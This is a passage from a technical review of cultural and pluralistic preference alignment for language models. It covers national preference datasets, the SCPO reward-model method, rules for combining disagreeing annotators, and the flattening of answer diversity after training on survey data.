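To find out how often this might happen, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with a default answer from Llama and three others that the researchers had selected to differ in values. The main analysis used two dimensions from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's work on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

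People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but the 21 language models in the study did not. When the models answered in English, they almost always fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, which contained only 41% of people's preference scores.

The 41% figure excludes every case in which people chose the default Llama answer over the three alternatives that differed in values. They chose the default between 35% of the time (in India) and 61% of the time (in the United States), while random choice would give 25%.

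Datasets like PRISM sample each answer independently, so the answers tend to share the models' usual values. Zhang and colleagues instead ask one model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. With this method, the average share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%. Each conversation in Community Alignment starts with three answers produced this way and one default answer, and in later turns all four are produced this way.

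The researchers also tested whether the more varied answers help a model learn. GPT-4o picked the answers to PRISM's prompts that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. One of their methods was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Llama-3.1-8B beat its untrained version on traditional values 56% of the time when trained with PRISM's original answers and 81% of the time when trained with the more varied ones. For survival values, the figures were 62% and 81%. Because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, this is evidence that variety makes a known preference easier to learn, but it doesn't show how people would have chosen.

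In the survey, the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries on these everyday prompts, even though people within each country disagreed a lot. This result is awkward for anyone building national reward models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that requests for travel tips or writing help may be too ordinary to reveal the differences that appear in answers to survey questions about God or abortion.

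### A little native data against generic data

Guo and colleagues used CARE to test whether native judgements are worth more than general preference data. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO, using the highest- and lowest-rated answer to each question. They then compared the results with DPO on three generic datasets. GPT-4o marked the answers to 150 held-out questions per language from 1 to 10, using a human reference answer. Averaged over the four models, the scores were as follows, with the approximate number of training pairs in brackets:

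| Training data | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| OpenOrca (generic) | 3.99 (2,100) | 5.11 (2,000) | 3.25 (12,900) |
| UltraFeedback (generic) | 4.18 (2,000) | 5.35 (1,700) | – |
| HelpSteer3 (generic) | – | 5.03 (1,100) | 3.42 (200) |
| CARE | 4.29 (644) | 5.75 (1,513) | 3.68 (757) |

CARE beat every generic dataset in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language. In the other two, UltraFeedback did slightly better for Llama in Arabic, and HelpSteer3 did slightly better for Mistral in Chinese. Guo and colleagues describe CARE as having 3 to 17 times fewer samples than the generic data, which is right for OpenOrca in Arabic and Japanese. But the Chinese datasets are similar in size to CARE, and HelpSteer3 is smaller than CARE.

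The gain in this comparison could come from the native ratings, the choice of questions, or both. CARE's training questions cover the same kinds of topics as its test, while the generic datasets are mostly about other things. MAPO, another of the paper's baselines, also trains on CARE but takes its preference signal from the model itself. It scored 4.25 in Arabic, 5.58 in Chinese and 3.55 in Japanese, achieving most of CARE's gain in Arabic, nearly two-thirds in Chinese and less than half in Japanese. MAPO is a different training method, so this comparison is rough, but training on cultural questions probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

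### How SCPO selects and weights preferences

CARE's experiments train the policy model directly. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) instead uses national preferences to train a reward model. Its method, SCPO, assumes that many of a country's preferences are ones that nearly everyone shares, and tries to concentrate on the rest.

The researchers took PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom as representing majority opinion. Each training example is a pair of answers to one prompt, one of which the participant rated higher. A general reward model scores both answers. With r₊ for its score of the answer the participant preferred and r₋ for its score of the other, the Bradley–Terry formula gives p, the probability that the general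 model agrees with the participant. The filter keeps a pair only if p is below a threshold τ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₊ − r₋)) < τ

At a τ of 0.5, it keeps exactly the pairs on which the general model prefers the answer that the participant rejected. Each remaining pair then gets a weight:

W = min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1)

The weight multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. β controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. With β at 1, the formulas give these results:

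| Gap (r₊ − r₋) | p | Kept at τ = 0.5 | Kept at τ = 0.7 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | No | No | – |
| +0.2 | 0.55 | No | Yes | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes | 0.82 |
| −2 | 0.12 | Yes | Yes | 0.14 |

A mild disagreement therefore counts about six times as much as a strong one. (At one point the paper defines strong disagreement as a high p, which contradicts both formulas. In the formulas, a low p means strong disagreement and a low weight.)

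This weighting reverses which pairs influence the model most. In Bradley–Terry training, the size of the gradient on the gap between two scores is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the stated preference, so a model learns most from the pairs it gets most wrong. Because the new reward model starts as a copy of the general one, the pair with a gap of −2 would start with a gradient size of 0.88 without weights, and the pair with a gap of −0.2 would start with 0.55. SCPO's weights reduce these to 0.12 and 0.45.

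The tuned version uses a τ of 0.7, so it also keeps pairs on which the general model mildly agrees with the participant, and gives them full weight. In the paper's tests, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of pairs kept from about 41% to 58%, so roughly three in ten of the kept pairs are not disagreements.

### Results in seven countries

Oh and colleagues used two test sets per country. The first has all the preferences of participants whom they had held back from training. The second has only the distinctive ones, meaning those where the general model prefers the answer that the participant rejected. With a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, as the general model, the percentages of correctly predicted preferences were:

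| Country | All: general model | All: plain fine-tuning | All: tuned SCPO | Distinctive: plain fine-tuning | Distinctive: tuned SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.54 | 60.03 | 59.89 | 25.55 | 28.10 |
| South Africa | 64.06 | 61.80 | 64.17 | 25.74 | 27.39 |
| New Zealand | 56.55 | 62.58 | 62.30 | 30.32 | 28.82 |
| Australia | 59.61 | 59.93 | 60.26 | 24.50 | 22.69 |
| Mexico | 51.64 | 60.93 | 63.39 | 34.46 | 40.68 |
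| Israel | 63.03 | 65.96 | 67.84 | 22.54 | 25.40 |
| Canada | 60.40 | 63.58 | 66.09 | 28.47 | 27.74 |
| Average | 58.55 | 62.12 | 63.42 | 27.37 | 28.69 |

Most of the improvement on all preferences comes from fine-tuning on national data, which adds 3.6 points, and SCPO adds another 1.3. Distinctive preferences are those where a participant disagreed with the general model, so that model scores 0 on them by construction, while guessing would score 50. Tuned SCPO scores 28.69, which means it still matches the general model on about 71% of these pairs.

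The differences between plain fine-tuning and SCPO are based on very few people. PRISM has between 47 and 91 participants born in each of these countries, and the test sets contain 15% of them, or roughly 7 to 14 people per country. The published percentages imply that Mexico's test set has 122 pairs, so SCPO's lead there is three pairs. Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings of language models. The paper's error bars cover repeated training runs, but not how much the results would vary with different participants. The paper describes no separate validation set, and the chosen τ was the one that did best on the test preferences, so the tuned scores may be slightly too high.

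The averages for the other versions show what each part of the method does:

| Method | All preferences | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.12 | 27.37 |
| Filter only | 46.87 | 63.01 |
| Weights only | 61.13 | 18.21 |
| More weight for strong disagreement | 56.62 | 46.70 |
| SCPO, untuned (τ = 0.5) | 62.72 | 40.57 |
| SCPO, tuned (τ = 0.7) | 63.42 | 28.69 |

Filtering without weights trains the model to reverse the general model's rankings, even where the participants agreed with them. Oh and colleagues therefore treat a high score on distinctive preferences as a possible sign of bias. This makes sense for the filter-only model, which did worse than chance on the full set of preferences. It is less convincing for untuned SCPO. Tuning raised SCPO's score on the full set by 0.7 points but lowered its score on the distinctive preferences by 12 points, so a developer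 who wants a Chilean reward model might reasonably prefer the untuned version.

The paper's tests of β support the same conclusion. The weight given to strong disagreements falls very sharply when β is 0.25 and gently when it is 4. Raising β from 0.25 to 4 roughly doubled average accuracy on distinctive preferences, from 18.57 to 37.91, without lowering average accuracy on all preferences, which went from 60.26 to 60.57.

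SCPO's filter seems to pick useful pairs. Oh and colleagues compared it with randomly selecting the same number of pairs, using the same weights. The filter averaged 63.73 on all preferences, and random selection averaged 60.26.

The gains mostly disappeared with a stronger general model, the 8-billion-parameter reward model from Tülu 3, an open project for training language models. It scored 62.55 on all preferences before any national training. Plain fine-tuning raised the score to 62.86 and SCPO's weights alone raised it to 63.01, but tuned SCPO lowered it to 61.79. Even without national training, the Tülu 3 model beat the OpenAssistant model with tuned SCPO in Chile, Australia and Canada. The OpenAssistant model may therefore have learned some general features of good answers from the Chilean preferences. Training on Mexican preferences and testing on Chilean ones would help to show how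 much of the gain is specific to one country.

### Testing the reward models on opinion surveys

Oh and colleagues also tested their reward models on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The questions come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). The dataset was designed for language models, which can give a probability for each option. The similarity between a model and a country is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answer distributions, averaged over the questions.

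For a reward model, Oh and colleagues treated the question as the prompt and each option as an answer. They then compared the reward scores with the share of people in the country who chose each option. A perfect match would score 100:

| Country | General model | Group Preference Optimization | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.04 | 83.16 | 92.57 |
| Australia | 82.10 | 82.78 | 81.76 |
| Mexico | 83.97 | 83.42 | 92.53 |
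| Canada | 82.85 | 83.73 | 91.87 |
| Average | 82.99 | 83.27 | 89.68 |

The second column of scores comes from an earlier method, *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which adds a separate module to a language model to predict a group's preferences. SCPO's gains of 8.6 to 9.5 points in three countries, on questions from a different source, are much larger than any on PRISM and appear to be the best evidence for the method.

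However, the table covers only four of the seven countries. GlobalOpinionQA has no South African data, and the researchers dropped New Zealand and Israel because plain fine-tuning had done better than SCPO there on PRISM. For Israel, it did better than untuned SCPO but not the tuned version. Leaving out countries where a method did badly tends to raise its average. The results also omit plain fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the filter and weights contributed anything.

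Like CultureRL's survey score, this measure can favour a model that rates the options about equally over one that strongly prefers the majority's answer. Training on disagreements pushes against the general model's preferences and could shrink the gaps between its ratings, which might raise the score without teaching it anything about Chile.

Oh and colleagues report each reward model's score only for its own country, so their results don't show whether the Chilean model, for example, matches Chile better than it matches Canada. That comparison would be useful because a model can match a country without having learned views specific to it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports a possible example in a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which matched its six closest countries about equally well. Those countries differed somewhat from one another, which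 suggests that the model had learned an average view.

Even a model that matched a country's survey answers perfectly would match only the national average. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that such averages hide variation within a country and that the surveys were not designed for testing models.

### Noise, culture or a mistake by the general model

Oh and colleagues give two reasons why SCPO puts less weight on choices that strongly disagree with the general model. First, they argue that when the general model is nearly undecided, a participant's choice may show a subtle but real cultural difference, whereas a strong disagreement goes against a broad consensus. Second, they assume that each rating reflects either a genuine preference or an error, and argue that an error becomes more likely as the disagreement grows.

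The second argument depends on how common genuine strong disagreements are. Suppose the general model is confident about 100 pairs, and participants disagree with it on 5 of them by mistake. If they also disagree on one other pair because of a real cultural difference, one in six disagreements is genuine, but with 15 such pairs, three in four are. SCPO would give the disagreements the same weights in both cases.

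Some strong disagreements look like errors. One of the most extreme examples in the paper is an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ends in stray computer code. Evidence from general preference data also shows that reward models can find bad labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), when two reward models together reversed an existing label, human checkers agreed with the reversal 92% of the time. They agreed only 57% of the time with a single older reward model, however, and SCPO relies on a single general model. The checkers were also assessing general preferences, so they could not say whether a label reflected a community's view.

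Mistakes may be more common in the pairs to which SCPO gives the most weight. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that ambiguous prompts tend to draw more disagreement. Oh and colleagues themselves note that ratings are noisy when two answers are of similar quality. If the general model's scores reflect quality even roughly, those are the pairs with small score gaps.

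The general model can also be wrong. A Canadian participant asked how to start learning Japanese and wondered whether they were too old. One answer addressed the question, while the other began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if continuing the participant's message. The participant rated the first answer higher (31 against 11), but the general model scored the second 6.25 points higher. With β at 1, SCPO gives the participant's sensible preference a weight of about 0.002.

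SCPO weights each pair of answers using only the general model's scores, so the weight doesn't reflect how far apart a participant rated the answers on PRISM's sliders. A Chilean participant rated two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, which is practically a tie, and the pair got a weight of 0.5. A Canadian participant showed a much clearer preference between two answers about Nietzsche, rating them 92 and 52, but that pair got a weight of 0.25.

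*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests deriving the weights from the annotators instead. A rating would count for less if the annotator is inconsistent, or if rewording the item tends to change people's answers. A consistent dissenter would keep full influence, but the weights would not show whether a community shares the dissent or only one person holds it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) warns that treating disagreement as noise assumes each item has a single true label.

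Repeated judgements of the same pair could separate these explanations:

| What happens when people judge the pair again | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same person changes their mind | Noise |
| The person repeats the choice, but others in the country disagree | Personal taste |
| Most people in the country agree, but people elsewhere don't | A distinctive national preference |
| Most people in every country agree | A mistake by the general model |

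Even ten judges per pair would make it much easier to tell real disagreement from mistakes. Suppose everyone in a country agrees with the general model, but each person has a 20% chance of picking the wrong answer by accident. A single judge will then disagree with the general model one time in five, but the chance that at least eight out of ten do so on a given pair is less than 1 in 10,000.

PRISM can't support these checks at scale because only one person judged each pair. Community Alignment has enough overlap between annotators on some prompts to separate personal taste from shared preferences. But the researchers told the model that wrote its prepared prompts to avoid politics and human rights, so overlap is lowest on some of the subjects where national differences are most likely.

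## What happens when annotators disagree

Suppose ten people in Germany compare the two answers about the farewell gift, and six prefer the one that says to open it now. One of the other four may have clicked the wrong button. Another may have pictured a scene where the group has already gone back to work, since the question doesn't rule that out. A third may never have thought about it and picked an answer only because the task required one. The fourth may really believe that opening a gift in front of people is rude. A reward model trained on these choices gets the same label from all four.

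Disagreement is common even in general preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of all pairs in *HelpSteer2*, a set of about 12,000 answer pairs, each rated by three to five people. It did not count pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so as disagreements.

### Errors, ambiguity and unsettled opinions

One way to find likely errors is to look for choices that no relevant principle supports. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better fitted each of 21 principles for chatbot behaviour. They call it a consensus when at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. Human annotators chose against the consensus 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.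 In 15% to 20% of all pairs, the principles conflicted, so annotators had to decide which mattered more.

A choice against the consensus isn't always a mistake. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, so the measure partly reflects disagreement with GPT-4o. The measure would also count an annotator as arbitrary for following a norm missing from the list, such as never refusing food from an older relative.

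In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether an annotation records a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. Their argument starts from survey research by Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

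Other answers record an opinion that the person formed on the spot. People choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", for instance. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these constructed preferences as weak evidence of what someone values, and non-attitudes as no evidence. They separate both from faults in the task, such as unclear instructions, and from genuine preferences, which should survive the following tests:

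| Test | What a changed judgement suggests |
|---|---|
| Show the same item again later | The annotator has no settled opinion |
| Reword the item but keep its meaning | The annotator formed the opinion on the spot |
| Change the order of the answers | The annotator took the first answer that seemed good enough |
| Ask about other items involving the same value | The annotator doesn't hold a stable position on that value |

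None of these tests detects an annotator who consistently reads the instructions in an unusual way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can rate consistently and still disagree with the other. Researchers would need to interview the annotators or compare how different groups use the word.

Few preference datasets repeat items, but PRISM happens to contain some. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person rated exactly the same prompt and answer at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54.

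These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also sorted the cases largely by content, on the view that nobody has a reason to feel strongly about a greeting. Some of the swings may instead come from the rating format. PRISM participants rated opening answers side by side, so an ordinary greeting might earn 100 next to three worse ones and 50 next to a better one.

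In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, some people rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 such comparisons, the person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes the data more permissive. But the ratings of someone who scores nearly everything above 90 can't vary much, so the filter may partly select strict raters. Demographic traits and political views explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer couldn't avoid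 the problem by recruiting annotators from different groups. It is still unknown whether such a filter improves a reward model.

### How pooling hides a minority

Now suppose that every annotation is careful and every preference is genuine, but two groups disagree. Group A makes up 70% of the annotators and prefers answer 1 in 80% of its judgements. Group B makes up 30% and prefers answer 1 in 20%. The pooled rate is:

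0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share that prefers answer 1:

| Training data | Share preferring answer 1 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 80% | +1.39 |
| Group B only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both groups | 62% | +0.49 |

A single reward model therefore scores answer 1 higher for everyone, while a model trained on group B alone would score answer 2 much higher. The pooled gap of 0.49 also looks like a mild shared preference, although the two groups have strong, opposing preferences.

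Training can turn that mild preference into near certainty. If β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy that best balances reward and penalty satisfies:

P(answer 1) / P(answer 2) = starting ratio × e^(gap / β)

If both answers start out equally likely, a β of 1 gives answer 1 a probability of 62%, the same as the pooled rate. With a β of 0.1, the probability is over 99%. Group B then almost always gets the answer it rejects in four out of five judgements.

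The result depends on who signs up to annotate. With equal numbers from each group, the gap is zero, and with 40% from group A, the reward model favours answer 2. The groups can also be age groups or regions, which differed in Re3Culture almost as much as countries did.

Pooled choices also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Say answer 1 is worth one point more than answer 2 to each person in group A, and four points less to each person in group B. Answer 1 wins the vote, but choosing it over answer 2 lowers average welfare by half a point. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies this kind of loss using distortion, a measure from voting theory that compares the best achievable average welfare with what a method delivers in the worst case.

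### Demographic groups, rating scales and voting rules

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such choices affect a trained model. Its 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings. A language model without safety training had written the answers, so that people would see some bad ones.

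About three people rated each answer, and their ratings on a five-point scale differed in 85.3% of cases. This counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement, so the percentage makes the conflict look greater than it is. Three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time.

Ratings differed between some demographic groups. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. The percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. The main results list no significant difference between Americans and Germans.

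Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

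These effects are small but statistically significant, so group differences carry over to the trained model. The definition of emotional awareness came from GPT-4o-mini, so a model could score lower because it matches what Black participants value. The results therefore don't show that Black participants' ratings produce less emotionally aware models.

How the ratings were combined mattered more. All of these models trained on toxicity ratings, and the table shows the change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning:

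| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and averaging the ratings did almost as well. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but averaging also erases disagreement. More likely, majority voting does worse because it discards information about degree. It turns ratings of 3, 3 and 5 into a 3, just as it does 3, 3 and 1. The rules also keep different amounts of data. Requiring full agreement discards about 85% of the answers, which could explain most of its poor result.

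The rating scale had a similar but smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five options, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. In a separate test of training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. Most of the cultural reward models use GRPO, so it would be useful to test whether this gap also appears on cultural data.

Most of these participants presumably want lower toxicity. The experiment shows which rule reaches that goal fastest, but it can't show which rule best represents people who disagree about the goal, which is the harder problem for cultural norms.

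### When several answers are acceptable

Two people can choose different answers without disagreeing much, because each might have accepted the other's choice. One Malaysian may say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that forcing a choice can create a conflict where annotators see none.

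They had 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models wrote one answer each per prompt. Three participants then marked every answer as acceptable or not, and could accept all of them or none. For n participants, the approval of answer y to prompt x is:

A(x, y) = (number who accept y) / n

A single-winner rule keeps only the answer with the highest A. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), that rule discarded at least one answer that two or more of the three participants had accepted. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about office communication, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business habits.

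The single-winner rule also gave a misleading picture of which answers had support. Answers in the first position won 57 prompts, those in the second 36 and those in the third 14. But a majority accepted the first answer on 79 prompts, the second on 80 and the third on 73. Because 41% of the prompts had no unique winner, the first position's lead was probably due in large part to how the researchers broke ties.

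The 79% figure can't distinguish shared approval of particular answers from general leniency. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence because participants coherently explained why they accepted the discarded answers, but the paper presents only a handful of these explanations.

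Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, but a reward model can give two answers nearly the same score instead of picking one winner. Later training turns that tiny gap into a strong push towards one answer when the policy is trained hard against the scores, or when GRPO divides by their standard deviation. Asking a yes-or-no question about whether each answer is acceptable would at least let a developer see that both are, and stop rewarding the difference between them.

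### Separate rewards, worst-off groups and distributions

Instead of pooling everyone's judgements, a developer can train a separate reward r_g for each group g. In the example above, group B's users would then get answer 2. But each reward is trained on less data, and group B's would have only 300 of the 1,000 judgements. The system also has to know, or guess, which group a user belongs to, and someone from group B who agrees with group A gets the wrong answer.

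Members of the same group rarely all agree either. Within the demographic groups in Ali and colleagues' study, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, far below the level needed for even tentative conclusions. A reward model for conservatives or for women would still average over a lot of disagreement.

Another option keeps one policy model but combines the group rewards explicitly. A weighted average uses a weight w_g for each group:

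r(x, y) = Σ w_g × r_g(x, y)

A method called MaxMin-RLHF instead protects whichever group does worst. It looks for the policy π that maximises the lowest average reward:

maximise over π: min over g of E[r_g(x, y)]

Suppose a third answer suggests asking the group whether they would like to see the gift opened, and 60% of each group approves of it. With approval as the reward, the two rules choose differently:

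| Answer | Group A | Group B | Weighted average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | **0.62** | 0.20 |
| Answer 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Ask the group | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

Protecting the worst-off group lowers average approval by two points here and triples group B's approval. Without the third answer, the average would fall by 12 points, because the best policy would give each remaining answer half the time, for an approval of 0.50 in both groups. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. A group with five careless annotators could steer the whole training run if its reward were the lowest.

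*APPA* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods like MaxMin-RLHF concentrate each update on the single worst-off group and ignore what the others contribute. It instead gives every group some weight and adjusts the weights during training, and it reports that this improves both the average result and the worst-off group's. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several aggregation rules in a setup where each group keeps its preference data private and sends back only rewards. Changing the weights during training doesn't remove the need to decide what counts as a fair result.

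A reward model can also predict the distribution of judgments a whole population would give an answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, writes this as p(y | x), the expected distribution of labels y for an item x.

A simple version predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models of this kind on comparisons that several people judged, and tests them against ordinary Bradley–Terry models. If rewards follow a normal distribution, with Φ as its cumulative probability, the chance that someone prefers answer 1 is:

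P = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves P unchanged, so pairwise choices alone can't distinguish a large difference in means with a lot of disagreement from a small difference with little. The model needs further information to fix the scale.

A mean and a standard deviation can also hide how people disagree. Four ratings of 2 and four of 4 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and so do six ratings of 3 with a single 1 and a single 5. The first community is split into two camps, while the second mostly agrees. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts the full distribution of ratings and finds that real ratings often form separate clusters. Its predictions had several peaks more often for answers on which people strongly disagreed.

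A model may not need much new training to learn the distribution of annotators' labels. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studies classifiers for online abuse and irony, not reward models. A small adjustment to an existing classifier recovered the spread of human labels almost as well as retraining. The adjusted classifier matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, but the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

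All of these methods need several judgements per item, which rules out datasets like PRISM. Reinforcement learning also needs one number per answer, so the developer still has to choose a rule for reducing the distribution of judgements to a single score. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, for example, would favour answers that nobody minds and penalise an answer that a minority badly wants.

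### Flattening after training on survey data

Training on survey answers can make a model match a country better on average but lose the differences between people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured both effects in *Aligned but Flattened*. They had six small open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) answer 31 World Values Survey questions as people from 14 countries. They then used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model, to train the models on answers from 20 other respondents per country.

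Alignment is the average similarity between a model's answers and those of the people it plays. Diversity uses the same similarity measure, S, but compares the model's answers for people i and j from different countries:

diversity = 100 × average of (1 − S(answer for i, answer for j))

The method was meant to teach models cultural differences, and it raised alignment in every model by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. But diversity, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 for the human respondents. In the most extreme case it dropped to 0.5, meaning the model gave almost the same answers whichever country it was simulating.

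The models had mostly learned to repeat popular answers. Human respondents chose the most common option about 50% of the time, and five of the six models did so more often after training on all 14 countries. People used 3.6 different options per question on average, while these models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

The fine-tuned models don't always choose the most popular answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the models always answered "not very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that "not very much" is moderate enough to stay close to many people's views. But "somewhat" would have been closer on average, so the models may have learned a poor answer from a small training set.

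Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO, PPO or GRPO. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, provides some evidence on reinforcement learning, with a different measure. It divides the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of human answers, separately for each country and question, so 1 means an equal spread. Ziaei trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on World Values Survey data from 12 countries and tested it on six new questions:

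| Training | Accuracy | Spread compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| GRPO, reward for matching the respondent | 38.6% | 0.70 |
| GRPO, reward for giving common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 |

Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the spread of answers even more than supervised fine-tuning, but in this study of one model and one survey, the effect depended on the reward. Rewarding a match with the individual respondent changed very little, while rewarding each answer by its popularity cut the spread to about a fifth of the human level, as one would expect when the majority answer always gets the highest reward. The log-ratio reward that Luo and colleagues tested avoids that incentive.

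A spread of 1 isn't a fair target for every model. Ziaei's models gave one best guess per person, based on a description of about 60 words, and people who fit the same description still differ. Ziaei estimates that even an ideal guesser would keep only about 31% of the human spread. A score of 0.62 therefore doesn't prove flattening by itself, but 0.21 is low even by this standard.

The losses were also uneven across countries. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the survey had the highest accuracy in the study, at 57.9%. It kept 70% to 87% of the human spread in the five Western countries, but only 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, barely helped.

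One of the six questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The same model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. That is a serious error if the model is meant to simulate Kenyan opinion, but few people would want a reward model to restore the missing variation in an assistant advising someone in Nairobi.

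## Whether the judgements stay the same when wording or language changes

A reward model can score answers inconsistently even when the people whose judgements it was trained on agree. Suppose it scores opening the farewell gift at once above waiting when both answers are in English, but reverses the order when the same answers are translated into German. The office, the gift and the norm are the same, so the language must have caused the reversal. A consistent model ranks answers the same way when the wording, language or format changes but the substance doesn't. It can still rank them differently for different countries, since customs about gifts differ.

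### CARB, a test of cultural judgement

The Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB) has 8,576 questions about ten cultures. Each question has four answers, one of which counts as right. Zhang and colleagues built it for the study in which they trained policy models with 17 reward models, and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

| Domain | Questions | Main sources | Example |
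|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 2,080 | Cultural Atlas; MANGO, a collection of statements about cultures | Which claims about Chinese etiquette are true? |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey | How would a Japanese person rate the benefits of technology? |
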